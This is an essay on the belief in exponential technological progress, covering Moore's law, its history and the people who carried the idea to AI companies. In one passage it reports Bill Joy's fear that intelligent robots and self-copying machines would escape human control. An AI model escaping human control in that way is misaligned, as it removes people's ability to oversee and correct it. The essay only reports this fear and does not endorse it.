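# The belief in exponential technological progress among programmers, and its part in the case for superintelligence

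## What exponential growth is, and what Moore's law says

Many programmers and engineers, above all in Silicon Valley, expect technology to keep improving exponentially, as computer chips did for decades. That expectation supports the argument that machines will reach human ability, then design better machines, and so become far more capable than any person. In *Silicon Valley is the Church of Moore's Law*, Karpf (2023) describes faith in accelerating technology as the most essential part of the region's ideology, more essential than its libertarianism or party politics. Karpf criticizes this faith, but he once shared it. He was a graduate student in the 2000s, when the internet changed so fast that the research literature could barely keep up.

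The belief is common among hackers. Among programmers the word means a good programmer, as Graham (2004) explains in *The Word "Hacker"*, though newspapers use it for people who break into computers. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, defines a hacker as someone who enjoys exploring the details of programmable systems and how to stretch them. It rejects the criminal sense and offers "cracker" for that.

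### Exponential growth

Exponential growth is growth in which a quantity keeps doubling in a fixed time, called the doubling time. It can be slow, although people often use "exponential" to mean "fast". Savings at 2 per cent annual interest grow exponentially, with a doubling time of about 35 years. A quantity that starts at A₀ and has a doubling time D reaches A₀ × 2^(t/D) after a time t.

Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, or about a thousand, and twenty multiply it by 1,048,576, or about a million. With a doubling time of two years, the thousandfold increase takes twenty years and the millionfold increase forty. Maciej Cegłowski, a San Francisco programmer who doubts that such growth can last, uses the example of folding paper in Idle Words' *Web Design* (2014). If someone could fold a sheet 50 times, the stack would reach nearly to the Sun and be half a proton wide. He concludes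 that exponential growth reaches large numbers very quickly and always runs into physical barriers.

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances up the vertical axis stand for equal multiples (10, 100, 1,000) rather than equal amounts (10, 20, 30). Exponential growth doubles a quantity at equal intervals, and each doubling lifts the line by the same distance, so the line is straight. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the line bends downward, growth has become slower than exponential, even if the quantity is still rising by large amounts every year.

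On an ordinary chart, the same data stay nearly flat for a long time and then rise steeply. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist and one of the belief's best-known advocates, considers the point where the line turns very important. Growth is hard to notice at first, he writes, but "beyond the knee of the curve it turns explosive and profoundly transformative". The blogger amitp (2005), in *singularity is near*, quotes that passage and answers that exponential curves do not have knees. The position of the apparent bend depends on where the chart ends. A quantity that doubles every two years is always at one eighth of its final height six years before the end of the chart. The bend therefore seems to come around 1985 on a chart that ends in 1991, but around 2015 on one that ends in 2021, where 1985 is in the flat part. The writer Kevin Kelly makes the same objection in The Technium's *The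 Singularity Is Always Near*, arguing that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn such a chart in 1800, he would have concluded that the explosion was happening then.

Kurzweil is partly right, because a growing quantity can cross a threshold that matters to people, such as the point at which a family can afford a computer, and the consequences may then come suddenly. But finding that threshold requires knowing about families and their budgets, and it can't be read from the shape of the curve.

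### S-curves and hyperbolic growth

An S-curve, or logistic curve, describes growth that starts out exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. In exponential growth, a quantity A rises at a rate kA, where k is a constant. The logistic equation subtracts a term for crowding, so the rate becomes kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. Crowding removes 1 per cent of the growth when A is at 1 per cent of the ceiling, half when A is at half the ceiling, and all of it when A reaches the ceiling.

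In hyperbolic growth, unlike exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, so the quantity passes every finite level within four years.

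The table shows how many years each doubling takes for a quantity that starts at 1. The S-curve has a ceiling of 100.

| Growth | Exponential | S-curve | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 4 to 8 | 2 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 8 to 16 | 2 | 2.3 | 0.25 |
| 16 to 32 | 2 | 2.6 | 0.13 |
| 32 to 64 | 2 | 3.8 | 0.06 |
| 64 to 128 | 2 | never | 0.03 |

The exponential and the S-curve are hard to tell apart for the first four doublings, and real measurements are much messier than these numbers. This difficulty underlies a long-running dispute between Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, a researcher who supplied much of Kurzweil's data. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) recounts that Modis thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential, while Kurzweil maintains that they disagree only about how long the levelling-off will take. Kurzweil has also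 argued that the long-term growth of computing is a series of S-curves, one for each technological paradigm. On this view, a single technology can level off without ending the larger trend, as long as another takes over. This also makes the larger trend harder to refute, because a critic has to show that no successor is coming.

A quantity can double faster and faster without its curve ever going vertical. If successive doublings took one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time would increase without limit, so there would be no date at which the curve went vertical. Ord therefore uses "hyperbolic" only for curves that go vertical at a definite date in the way a hyperbola does. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The claim is that a hyperbola may fit some stretch of the record better than an exponential does, before growth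 reaches some limit.

### Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a tiny electronic switch, and a chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many of them. Intel's *Press Kit* includes the condition that the doubling comes "with minimal rise in cost", which popular versions of the law tend to omit.

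Moore's law was about cost from the start. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, was research director at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he asked how many components a chip should hold to make each component as cheap as possible. With few components, each one bears a large share of the cost of the silicon and the package. With too many, defects ruin a growing fraction of the chips. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put the number that minimized the cost per component at 50 and estimated that it had been doubling roughly every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his trend line through five points, for chips developed between 1959 and 1964. He was confident that the rate would hold in the short term and less sure about the longer term, though he saw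 no reason why it should not hold for at least ten years.

Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) explained the exponential as the product of several trends. Sixteen annual doublings from the single transistor of 1959 come to an increase of about 65,000-fold in components per chip. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines and spaces had packed components about 32 times more densely. He credited the remaining factor of about 100, the largest of the three, to cleverer circuits and devices that wasted less of the silicon. He expected larger chips and finer lines to go on contributing as before, but thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. So he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

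The slower rate has held up. The average microprocessor had 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, according to Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts*. The count grew 25-million-fold, doubling every 2.03 years on average. Moore's law is an empirical observation rather than a law of nature, and Intel says it became a target for the company and its competitors. The growth was therefore partly the result of people trying to keep to the predicted rate.

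### Faster computers and accelerating technology

Programmers often use "Moore's law" to mean more than growth in transistor counts. Chetan Murthy, who has programmed professionally since 1986, wrote in a comment under Karpf's essay that people in the business take it to cover exponential growth in many capabilities, including storage and network bandwidth. The popular version is simply that computers always get faster.

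For a long time the difference between transistor count and speed hardly mattered to computer buyers, because the two rose together. Around 2005, speed stopped keeping up. According to Cegłowski's Idle Words talk, Intel was working on a 7 GHz processor, whose internal clock ticks seven billion times a second, and the chip gave off 150 watts of heat. Intel began putting several processors, or "cores", on each chip instead. Transistor counts kept rising, but software no longer ran faster on each new generation of chips unless programmers wrote it to use the cores.

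Speed, storage and energy use each follow their own trend. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) gives a doubling time of 1.5 years for the computational capacity of computers between 1975 and 2009, compared with two years for transistor counts. Progress in one area helps the others, but each trend can slow separately, and the doubling time of one does not apply to the others.

A much larger claim is that technology as a whole advances exponentially. Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns and argues that each technology helps to build the next. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, likewise says that "technological progress follows an exponential curve". In support, he compares the present with the world 15 years ago, before smartphones; 150 years ago, before combustion engines; 1,500 years ago, before industrial machines; and 15,000 years ago, before agriculture. If these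 count as equal steps, the gaps between them shrink about tenfold each time, which would make the growth hyperbolic rather than exponential. But counting back from the present in powers of ten produces shrinking gaps in any century. Karpf instead compares equal periods, setting the personal computer, the web and the smartphone (1980 to 2020) beside the car, the radio, the telephone and the first airlines (1900 to 1940), and sees no obvious acceleration.

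A reader objected in a comment under the essay that Karpf offers no benchmark for what would make an era special. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to Altman. Technological progress has no unit comparable to the number of transistors on a chip. The choice of measure can even determine whether growth is exponential, as Ord shows with chess programs. Their improvement has been roughly linear on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is a logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which determines a player's odds of beating a given opponent, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. The claim that chips improved exponentially is therefore much better defined than the claim that technology did, and evidence for the first is weak evidence for the second.

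### From chips to superintelligence

A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps build a better AI system, which then does the same. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that speeds up and soon far exceeds human ability. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965. The singularity is the hypothetical point after which machine-driven change is too fast for humans to predict.

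These terms are easily confused. Ord applies "recursive self-improvement" even where humans still do almost all of the work, and even where the gains quickly fizzle out, so recursive self-improvement in his sense need not start an explosion. "Singularity" also has a mathematical meaning, the vertical line that a hyperbola approaches, but the futurists' singularity does not require one. Kurzweil thought a mathematical singularity unlikely because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

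Kelly, in The Technium, attributes the argument that joins these ideas to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Spelled out in full, it runs as follows:

1. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled at a steady rate for decades.
2. This growth, or an equivalent growth in computing power, will continue.
3. With enough computing power, machines will match people at intellectual work.
4. Such machines will then design better machines, which will design better ones still.
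5. Each round of improvement will come faster than the last, and the result will be superintelligence.

The past growth in transistor counts is a matter of record, but its continuation is a forecast. The claim that this growth will bring machines to human ability depends on what intelligence requires, and transistor counts are evidence for it only if computing power is what machines lack. Kelly also questions the step to self-improvement. He observes that a chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant but still cannot make a mind smarter than its own, and he regards it as only an assumption that people are clever enough to start the process.

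Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so the prediction that the rounds of improvement will speed up needs separate support. If Moore's law held for another century, transistor counts would still double every two years at the end of it. The doublings would get shorter only if machines did enough of the research to speed up each improvement by more than the growing difficulty of the research slowed it down. Good's argument does not depend on Moore's law, because it starts from a machine that already surpasses people at every intellectual task, including designing machines, however that machine came to be built.

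## How chip makers kept Moore's law going and programmers came to rely on it

When Moore made his forecast in 1965, engineers could still wire separate transistors together, and it was not obvious that integrated circuits would be cheaper. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* explains that chips with eight transistors worked about as often as single transistors did, because defects take up space and a single flaw can ruin two neighbouring transistors. One argument against integrated circuits wrongly treated these failures as independent. By that reasoning, if one transistor in ten were faulty, all eight transistors on a chip would work only 43 per cent of the time. Moore plotted his five points as evidence that integration would be economical.

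### From five points to a rule

Moore thought that progress required no fundamental research and that "only the engineering effort is needed", but his data were thin. Ethan Mollick (2006), in a history of the law, reports that the last of the five points was a chip Fairchild had not yet released. The technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, points out that Moore had cost curves for only two years up to then. The cheapest design held about 10 components in 1962 and about 50 in 1965, doubling roughly every 15 months. At that rate the cheapest chip of 1975 would have held about 11,000 components, not the 65,000 Moore forecast. He got his yearly doubling from the component counts of actual chips, which he treated as if they were the cheapest designs.

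By 1975 Moore had switched to charting the most complex chips on the market. His chart had no points between 1965 and 1968, and he later explained that he could find almost no products from those years that came close to what factories could make. According to Mollick, chips from those years would have fallen below the trend line.

The newest point on the chart was a memory chip that stored 16,384 bits. Tuomi found that Moore plotted it at roughly 32,000 components but used 64,000 in his calculation. That type of memory soon failed commercially because background radiation disturbed it. The slowdown that Moore expected by 1980 began almost immediately. He was right about the new rate, but the chips of the late 1970s held fewer components than he had forecast.

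Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, published versions of the same chart in *Science* and *Scientific American* in 1977. Moore had described it as a count for "complex integrated circuits". Noyce dropped the word "complex", so readers could take the chart to show an unbroken rise of almost twenty years for chips in general. Mollick suspects that the popular belief in an exact law began with these articles, though he admits his evidence is circumstantial.

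### From a forecast to a schedule

Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anybody was planning a business around the 1975 forecast. By the mid-1980s, people in the chip industry closely associated the industry's pace with Moore's law, and Mollick thinks competition from Japan did much to set that pace.

The competition was over memory chips, which buyers chose mainly on price because one firm's chip could replace another's. Costs fell quickly as a factory's output rose, so the first firm to sell a new generation could cut its prices before its rivals had begun selling theirs. Between 1976 and 1979 the Japanese government brought five electronics companies together in a research programme and paid 40 per cent of the cost, a quarter of a billion dollars. Most American firms tried to build the next generation, the 64-kilobit chip, with new techniques that would also serve for the generation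 after, and they ran into delays. The Japanese firms improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier.

Delays at a few American firms would once have held up a whole generation of chips, but now a foreign rival would take their customers. Trying to beat the expected pace was also risky, because an ambitious design could make a firm late.

Firms lost out to competitors if they missed the date, but they also needed to know years ahead what the date would be. In his book *The Long Arm of Moore's Law*, the historian Mody treats Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy that required enormous investments. He explains the mechanism in *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, published in IEEE Spectrum. Making a chip takes many interdependent steps, and different firms supply the tools and materials for each. A change to one step forces changes to the steps before and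 after it, so everyone involved has to start work long before the new chip exists.

Splitting research among many organisations made this harder. Fairchild and Intel kept their researchers close to the factory floor and left most long-range work to others. Over time that work moved to equipment makers, universities, governments and research consortia, which could not see everything the others were doing. If all of them expected the same improvement by the same year, each could work towards it without knowing the others' plans. For example, a toolmaker could design equipment for finer lines, expecting suitable materials to be ready too.

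The industry wrote these expectations down in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, where experts from around the world agreed on targets for almost every part of the manufacturing process. The 2001 edition covered the years up to 2016. It distinguished a chip's first demonstration and its introduction from its volume production. Manufacturers had demonstrated a one-gigabit memory chip in 1997 and introduced it in 1999, but volume production was not expected until 2003. Suppliers and customers could prepare for a chip years before it was made in quantity.

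Mody argues that the forecast helped produce the growth it predicted, and calls it "an engine, not a camera", a phrase the sociologist Donald MacKenzie used about economics. This fits the later decades better than the early ones. By Moore's own account, nobody was planning around his numbers in the 1970s, when the doubling time lengthened from one year to two. A shared schedule also explains why the improvements came regularly better than it explains why they came every two years, because the industry could not have kept to a six-month target just by agreeing on it.

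### How well the law fits the data

Tuomi rejects the self-fulfilling account. He credits the growth to unusual demand. Calculators, the personal computer and the web each created a market for chips when manufacturers could make more than they could sell. But Tuomi also describes how Noyce, while still at Fairchild in the early 1960s, promised to sell chips for much less than they cost to make, because he expected the cost to fall. Other firms adopted the practice. Low prices brought in customers, whose orders helped to bring the cost down, so even in Tuomi's account the expectation of progress helped to cause it.

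His other objection is that people kept restating the law. In the 1980s they began to say that transistor counts doubled every 18 months, which Moore had never said. Denning (2017) attributes the 18 months to Moore's Intel colleague David House, who applied it to speed, because processors' clocks were also getting faster. Others applied the law to the power of whole computers and then to the price of computing. Moore joked that "if Gore invented the Internet, I invented the exponential", and complained that people gave his name to everything that changed exponentially.

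Doubling every 18 months instead of every two years makes a large difference over a few decades. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. Doubling every two years would have given about 52 million by 2000, and doubling every 18 months about 1.5 billion. Prices also fell more slowly than the claimed halving every 18 months, which would require a fall of 37 per cent a year. Studies up to 1990 mostly found that the price of computing, adjusted for quality, fell by 20 to 30 per cent a year.

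Even the two-year version of Moore's law averages over uneven progress. Tuomi calculated that transistor counts on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, then every 33 months, and then every 54 months in the Pentium families of the 1990s. The counts later jumped when Intel moved memory from separate chips onto the processor.

Other measures grew more steadily. Mollick examined 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that their density doubled about every 26 months. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* gives a doubling time of 2.2 years for the density that successive manufacturing processes allowed between 1994 and 2002. So some of the unevenness Tuomi found probably came from Intel's choices about what to build rather than from the underlying technology.

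Tuomi expected Moore's law to become an increasingly misleading guide to the future. He was wrong about transistor counts, which kept doubling almost exactly every two years from the Pentium 4 until 2021. His warning was more accurate for the popular versions of the law, since processor speed stalled within a few years of his paper.

### What programmers learned from it

In *Moore's Law Disputed*, Kumiorava (2003) shared Tuomi's paper on Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers. An editor added that the law had lasted much longer than the people who kept predicting its end. The editor missed Tuomi's point that the common versions of the law had never been true. But programmers had little need for an exact law, because they only had to know roughly what computers would be able to do by the time their software was ready.

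If a program needs eight times the power of an ordinary computer, ordinary computers will be able to run it after three doublings, which take four and a half years on the 18-month version of the law and six years on the two-year version. It can therefore make sense to start writing the program before most people can run it. Cringely (2013), in *breaking moores law*, thinks the law's power lay in this predictability, which let people take chances on the future and usually get away with them. His example of people who did this deliberately is the Computer Science Lab at Xerox PARC, a research centre in Silicon Valley.

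Businesses could make the same bet. Chetan Murthy, the programmer who commented under Karpf's essay, paraphrases Jim Gray, a pioneer of transaction-processing databases, as advising people to find something that is expensive today but likely to become much cheaper, and to build a business that uses a great deal of it. The business may lose money at first but becomes profitable as the price falls. This was Noyce's pricing strategy applied to companies that used chips. Murthy adds that much of Silicon Valley's later success had little to do with this strategy. He argues that cheaper communications made one small part of Uber's business easier, but that Uber planned to profit by driving out competitors and then raising its fares.

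Customers got used to waiting for prices to fall. Karpf went through the product reviews in the first five years of *Wired* magazine and found laptops at $6,000 and flat-screen televisions at $8,000. Anyone who could not afford them could wait a couple of years and buy something better for half the price. New computers also became outdated quickly. The desktop that Karpf took to university in 1997 could barely run the version of Windows that Microsoft released in 2001.

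Faster hardware also made slow software more tolerable. Tuomi reports that Moore had run Windows 3.1 happily on a 60 MHz processor, but found that many tasks took longer under Windows 95 on a processor with more than three times the clock speed. Software gets slower faster than hardware gets faster, a tendency programmers call Wirth's law. This was useful to chip makers, because a new version of Windows that ran badly on an old computer gave people a reason to buy a new one, and those sales helped pay for the next improvement in hardware.

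By 2014 Cegłowski thought the conditions that had made these habits sensible were gone. In his Idle Words talk he called the result an "exponential hangover". Developers, for example, kept adding layers to their software in the hope that hardware would catch up. He complained that a page of essentially formatted text on the blogging site Medium took ten seconds to appear on a recent computer.

Another was a tendency to discount the present. When a quantity keeps doubling, each new step is as large as everything before it combined. For example, 1, 2, 4 and 8 add up to 15, and the next number is 16. A programmer who thinks of technology this way will feel that only the next big thing is worth working on. Cegłowski connects this with neglect of the past, and he estimates from the bookmarking site he runs that about 5 per cent of saved web pages vanish every year. He also blames this way of thinking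 for a kind of despair, since people see little point in working hard on something that will be obsolete in months, and for the belief that a business is worth starting only if it can become enormous.

The arithmetic is correct for transistors, but it doesn't follow that the next technology will matter as much as all the earlier ones. Old technologies can remain essential, as Cegłowski's own examples show. In 2014 the operating system behind most of the internet was 45 years old, and the protocols that connected its devices were 40. His account of the habits rests mostly on anecdotes, and he was trying to persuade an audience of designers. Still, Moore's complaint about Windows suggests that the software bloat, at least, was real.

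### The money behind the curve

Kevin Kelly argues that the pace of Moore's law is inherent in the materials, so people can do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down. The historian David Brock compares Moore's law to a law passed by Congress, one that the industry's leading institutions agreed to uphold. Mody, who sets out both views in IEEE Spectrum, accepts that the materials limited how fast engineers could learn to make things smaller. But he points out that if the market for processors disappeared, firms would have neither the money nor the incentive to continue.

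Intel's history supports him. In the mid-1980s it had a leading design for the next generation of memory chips, but Moore and his colleagues estimated that they would need $400 million for new factories. Nobody in the business was making money, so Intel gave up that kind of memory. Tuomi reports that the cost of a new chip factory also rose roughly exponentially, reaching $2 billion by 2002.

The people who depended on Moore's law had little reason to notice the work that sustained it. Mody thinks that even the heads of chip companies felt bound by the pace, because they believed that their competitors and suppliers were bound by it. Programmers were even further removed, since for decades they got a faster machine every few years without doing any of the work on the chips. Sustaining the growth in transistor counts took organized effort, rising investment and a growing number of researchers,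 and anyone who extends the curve into the future has to assume that all three will continue.

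## How the belief spread from mailing lists to AI companies

Programmers can expect chips to keep getting faster without expecting machines ever to surpass people. The second belief came from a small group who, in the 1990s, met mainly through science fiction and e-mail. Several of them later wrote the books and ran the forums that the founders of AI companies read.

### Vernor Vinge's readers

The idea that progress speeds up is older than the computer. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal output doubled, and he later predicted that progress would turn into "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. According to *Making AI Inevitable*, in 1983 Vernor Vinge became the first to claim in print that a technological singularity was inevitable. He developed the idea in a 1993 paper for NASA.

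Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, and programmers already knew him for his fiction. In his novella *True Names* (1981), hackers meet in a shared virtual world, hide their real names from the government and fight a hostile AI for control of a worldwide network. Kevin Kelly called it "a cult classic among hackers" in a 1995 *Wired* article, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Vinge's Singular Vision*. Vinge recalled in Salon's *Vernor Vinge, online prophet* (1999) that a friend told him the story was too far out when it first appeared, then reread it four years later and found it too conventional.

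Readers who had seen some of Vernor Vinge's fiction come true were ready to listen to his predictions, although being right about virtual worlds is weak evidence about superintelligence. Vinge proposed that faster chips would lead to the singularity. Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* says that his two essays, from 1983 and 1993, contain basically all the concepts that AI engineers still argue about.

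Vinge was less certain than many of his readers. He told Salon that the complexity of software was the main obstacle to intelligent computers, and he set his novel *A Deepness in the Sky* in a universe where computers never get past a certain level. In a September 1998 message to a mailing list, he ranked a very sudden singularity as the most likely outcome. The second most likely, he wrote, was that people would fail to manage complex software, so no singularity would happen.

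### The Extropians

The mailing list belonged to the Extropians, a group of libertarians and technological optimists who wanted to overcome the limits of the human body, including death. The philosopher Max More helped start their magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988. The list followed in 1991 and the first conference in 1994. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story in the *Observer*, called them "a boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". McClellan talked to one young man in Los Angeles about the kind of body the man wanted after he had "uploaded" his mind to a computer.

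The magazine had only several thousand subscribers, but *The Extropian Creed* names well-known supporters of the movement: Kelly, Kurzweil, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler.

Members of the list argued about what Vinge had left open. In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to keep the discussion to exactly what Vinge claimed and why anyone should believe it, but he gave up within two weeks. He complained that many people expected a big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. Vinge's replies persuaded Hanson that by "singularity" Vinge meant only that big changes would come once superhuman minds existed. Vinge's views on how soon and how fast the changes would come were separate opinions, which he did not defend.

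Eliezer Yudkowsky, a programmer then in his late teens, answered with a parody in which each expert describes the singularity in terms of his own profession. The mathematician finds that his models break down, the nanotechnologist finds complete control over matter, and the economist finds one more revolution that will proceed at a knowable pace. The parody also suggests that the idea spread easily because people could expect a singularity without agreeing on a mechanism or a date, and because evidence against one version did not refute the others.

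The group influenced others mainly through what its members did afterwards. In a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, More lists Hanson, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the participants, and reports that the novelist Charles Stross took the ideas for *Accelerando* from years of reading the list. More adds, a little ruefully, that this happened before Silicon Valley gave millions to organizations that grew out of the movement. *a double feature on the extropians* traces their influence to the rationalists, who study how to reason better, and the effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good.

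### *Wired*, Kurzweil and Joy

*Wired* reached people who would never have joined such a mailing list. In its first issue, in 1993, founding editor Louis Rossetto wrote that the digital revolution was bringing "social changes so profound their only parallel is probably the discovery of fire". The magazine's writers applied the chip industry's pattern of exponential progress to the economy and politics. George Gilder, for example, was sure telecommunications would have its own version of Moore's law.

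In 1997 the futurists Peter Leyden and Peter Schwartz wrote a cover story called "The Long Boom", which described a boom that had begun in 1980 and would last until 2020. They expected new technology to end poverty and hunger, cure cancer and take people to Mars by then. A sidebar listed ten developments that could prevent this, among them an uncontrollable plague and a Russia run by kleptocrats.

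Leyden later conceded that all ten had happened in some form, but maintained that the main story had still come true. Internet users had grown from 25 million to 4 billion, and China had brought 800 million people out of extreme poverty. Karpf, in *The Curse of the Long Boom*, replies that people who rework their predictions to show that they were right will never learn anything from them. Leyden and Schwartz did well at predicting the growth of the network, which was exponential for a time, but did badly on medicine, space travel and politics, where nobody had measured a steady doubling.

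Kurzweil stated the belief as a law and added dates. In books published from 1990 onwards, he argued that the exponential growth of computing was part of a much older pattern, running from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, through the evolution of brains and human technology, to a singularity in the mid-2040s. He also estimated when computers would match the human brain, which gave readers specific dates to debate. Vinge had thought that the technical route to the singularity could not yet be predicted and did not matter much, but Kurzweil charted it one technology at a time.

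Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, took Kurzweil's forecasts seriously and was horrified. He had written much of the Berkeley version of Unix and the text editor vi, which programmers still use. In April 2000 he published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy had expected chips to stop improving around 2010, but progress in molecular electronics, which would build circuits from single molecules, convinced him that computers could keep improving until about 2030 and become a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He feared that intelligent robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines that could copy themselves would escape human control, and he wanted scientists to give up some lines of research.

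A commenter called "ancien regime" under Karpf's essay remembers Joy's article as a major shock, because programmers revered him. It also came out just as the internet bubble burst. Joy had helped build the industry he now wanted to partly restrain, so his acceptance of the trend is hard to attribute to wishful thinking or salesmanship.

In 2008 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, on a NASA site in Silicon Valley, to teach the idea to people who ran businesses. The unaccredited school offered executives and founders short courses on fields that the teachers considered exponential, including AI, robotics and biotechnology. Students learned to plan on the assumption that costs would keep falling. Jim Gray had given similar advice to people starting companies, but he had told them to find a particular resource whose price was falling. A course on exponential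 technologies in general makes it easier to skip that step.

### From LessWrong to the laboratories

Yudkowsky had come across Vinge's writing in a public library. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalls reading one sentence, on page 47 of a collection of Vinge's stories, about the point at which the world passes beyond human understanding. He decided at once that Vinge was right and that this would be his life's work. Within months he had written his own essay on the singularity, large parts of which he soon considered wrong.

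Yudkowsky saw the singularity as something to build. In March 1999 a mailing list opened for people who wanted to bring it about as fast as possible. Its announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians*, limited discussion to specific projects and immediate choices, and ruled out futuristic debate. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, which at first aimed to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI. Within a few years he had concluded that superhuman AI would probably be dangerous unless its makers first solved some very hard problems, and the institute began working on them.

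In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a website for essays and discussion about clear thinking. Many readers came for the material on probability and common errors of reasoning, and found the arguments about AI there. They also learned to state forecasts as probabilities. In this community "your timelines" came to mean how many years you expect it to take for machines to reach human level. People who give such a number assume, as Vinge did, that there will be a recognizable moment when machines reach that level.

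Bostrom took a more cautious version of the belief to universities and governments. *Making AI Inevitable* explains that he replaced Vinge's claim of inevitability with two conditions, both of which he considered likely but not certain: current trends had to continue, and superintelligence had to be technically feasible. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) strongly influenced elite opinion on the dangers of AI.

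The belief also spread through startups. Paul Graham, the programmer who explained the word "hacker" in 2004, co-founded the investment firm Y Combinator in 2005 and launched the discussion site Hacker News two years later. He taught founders to think in exponentials, though he was writing about companies rather than superintelligence. In a 2012 essay he defined a startup as a company designed to grow fast and gave 5 to 7 per cent a week as a good rate. At 5 per cent a week, a company is almost 13 times larger after a year, and at 7 per cent it is about 34 times larger. For a founder who checks the growth rate every week, exponential growth is an ordinary target. No company can keep it up for long, because a firm that started with a thousand customers and grew 7 per cent a week would have more customers than there are people on Earth in less than five years.

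The founders of two leading AI companies had close ties to these circles. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* around 2000 and credits it with persuading him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. He forecast on his blog that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s, and he kept that forecast for years. He and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, one of DeepMind's first large investors, through the Singularity Institute's annual conference.

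Sam Altman was in the first group of founders that Y Combinator funded, ran the firm from 2014 to 2019 and co-founded OpenAI in 2015. His essay "Moore's Law for Everything" (2021) combines most of these ideas. He calls the coming revolution "unstoppable" and repeats the self-improvement argument, expecting the revolution to speed up as smart machines help people make smarter ones. Like Rossetto in 1993, he compares the change to the discovery of fire.

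Altman added a forecast about the price of ordinary goods, asking readers to imagine that housing, education, food and clothing halved in cost every two years for decades. After twenty years, a house that cost $300,000 to build would cost about $290. He reasoned that labour is the main cost at many stages of production, and that AI and robots would supply it for very little. Chips became cheaper because engineers could keep making transistors smaller, but there is no equivalent method for houses. His forecast therefore depends entirely on machines that can do nearly all human work, and the history of chip prices is little evidence for it. Altman also proposed to tax companies and land and distribute the proceeds to every citizen, so he did not assume that abundance would spread on its own.

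### Karpf's thesis and the role of money

According to Karpf, the rest of Silicon Valley's outlook follows from its belief that technology is accelerating. In this view, engineers and investors drive history, and older institutions will soon give way to them. A company should pursue growth before profit, because whoever dominates a new field will define it. Inequality can wait because everyone will eventually be rich. Legislators are too slow to keep up and should stay out of the way. Karpf considers that last point self-serving but grants that it was partly true in the 1990s, when the internet changed completely within a few years. He thinks this belief in acceleration survived because the winners of that period became the next generation's investors and took their fortunes as proof that they had been right.

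Karpf's main evidence comes from *Wired*. In *Rescuing the Future from Silicon Valley*, an interview with Hendrix (2022), he describes reading 25 years of the magazine from cover to cover in about six weeks in 2018. The early issues described an internet that was constantly changing. From about 2010 the writers kept announcing radical change, through 3D printing, Google's computerized glasses and virtual reality, but daily life on the internet stayed much the same. Karpf had also made this mistake. In 2012 he wrote that the internet of 2022 would surely be radically different, but in 2022 the dominant services were those of 2012 plus TikTok.

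Karpf's findings are good evidence that the rhetoric outlasted the conditions that had justified it, but weaker evidence about technology as a whole. The same companies can stay dominant because nobody invents anything, or because they buy their challengers, as Karpf mentions Facebook did. Transistor counts also kept doubling throughout the decade in which he found the internet barely changing.

Karpf's record on particular forecasts is mixed. He doubted the metaverse, a shared virtual world that Mark Zuckerberg promoted, as early as 2021. In *Oh no how what will happen to my pretend-mansion now?*, he pronounces it dead after Zuckerberg had spent over $80 billion. On AI he was too dismissive. He told Hendrix in 2022 that the science was fundamentally the same as before, although he thought AI had a better claim to real breakthroughs than the metaverse or cryptocurrency. The podcaster Dwarkesh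 Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, says that models in 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in 2026 a model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. These problems are among the hardest in mathematics. Karpf now calls the comparison between the metaverse and AI "interesting-but-inexact".

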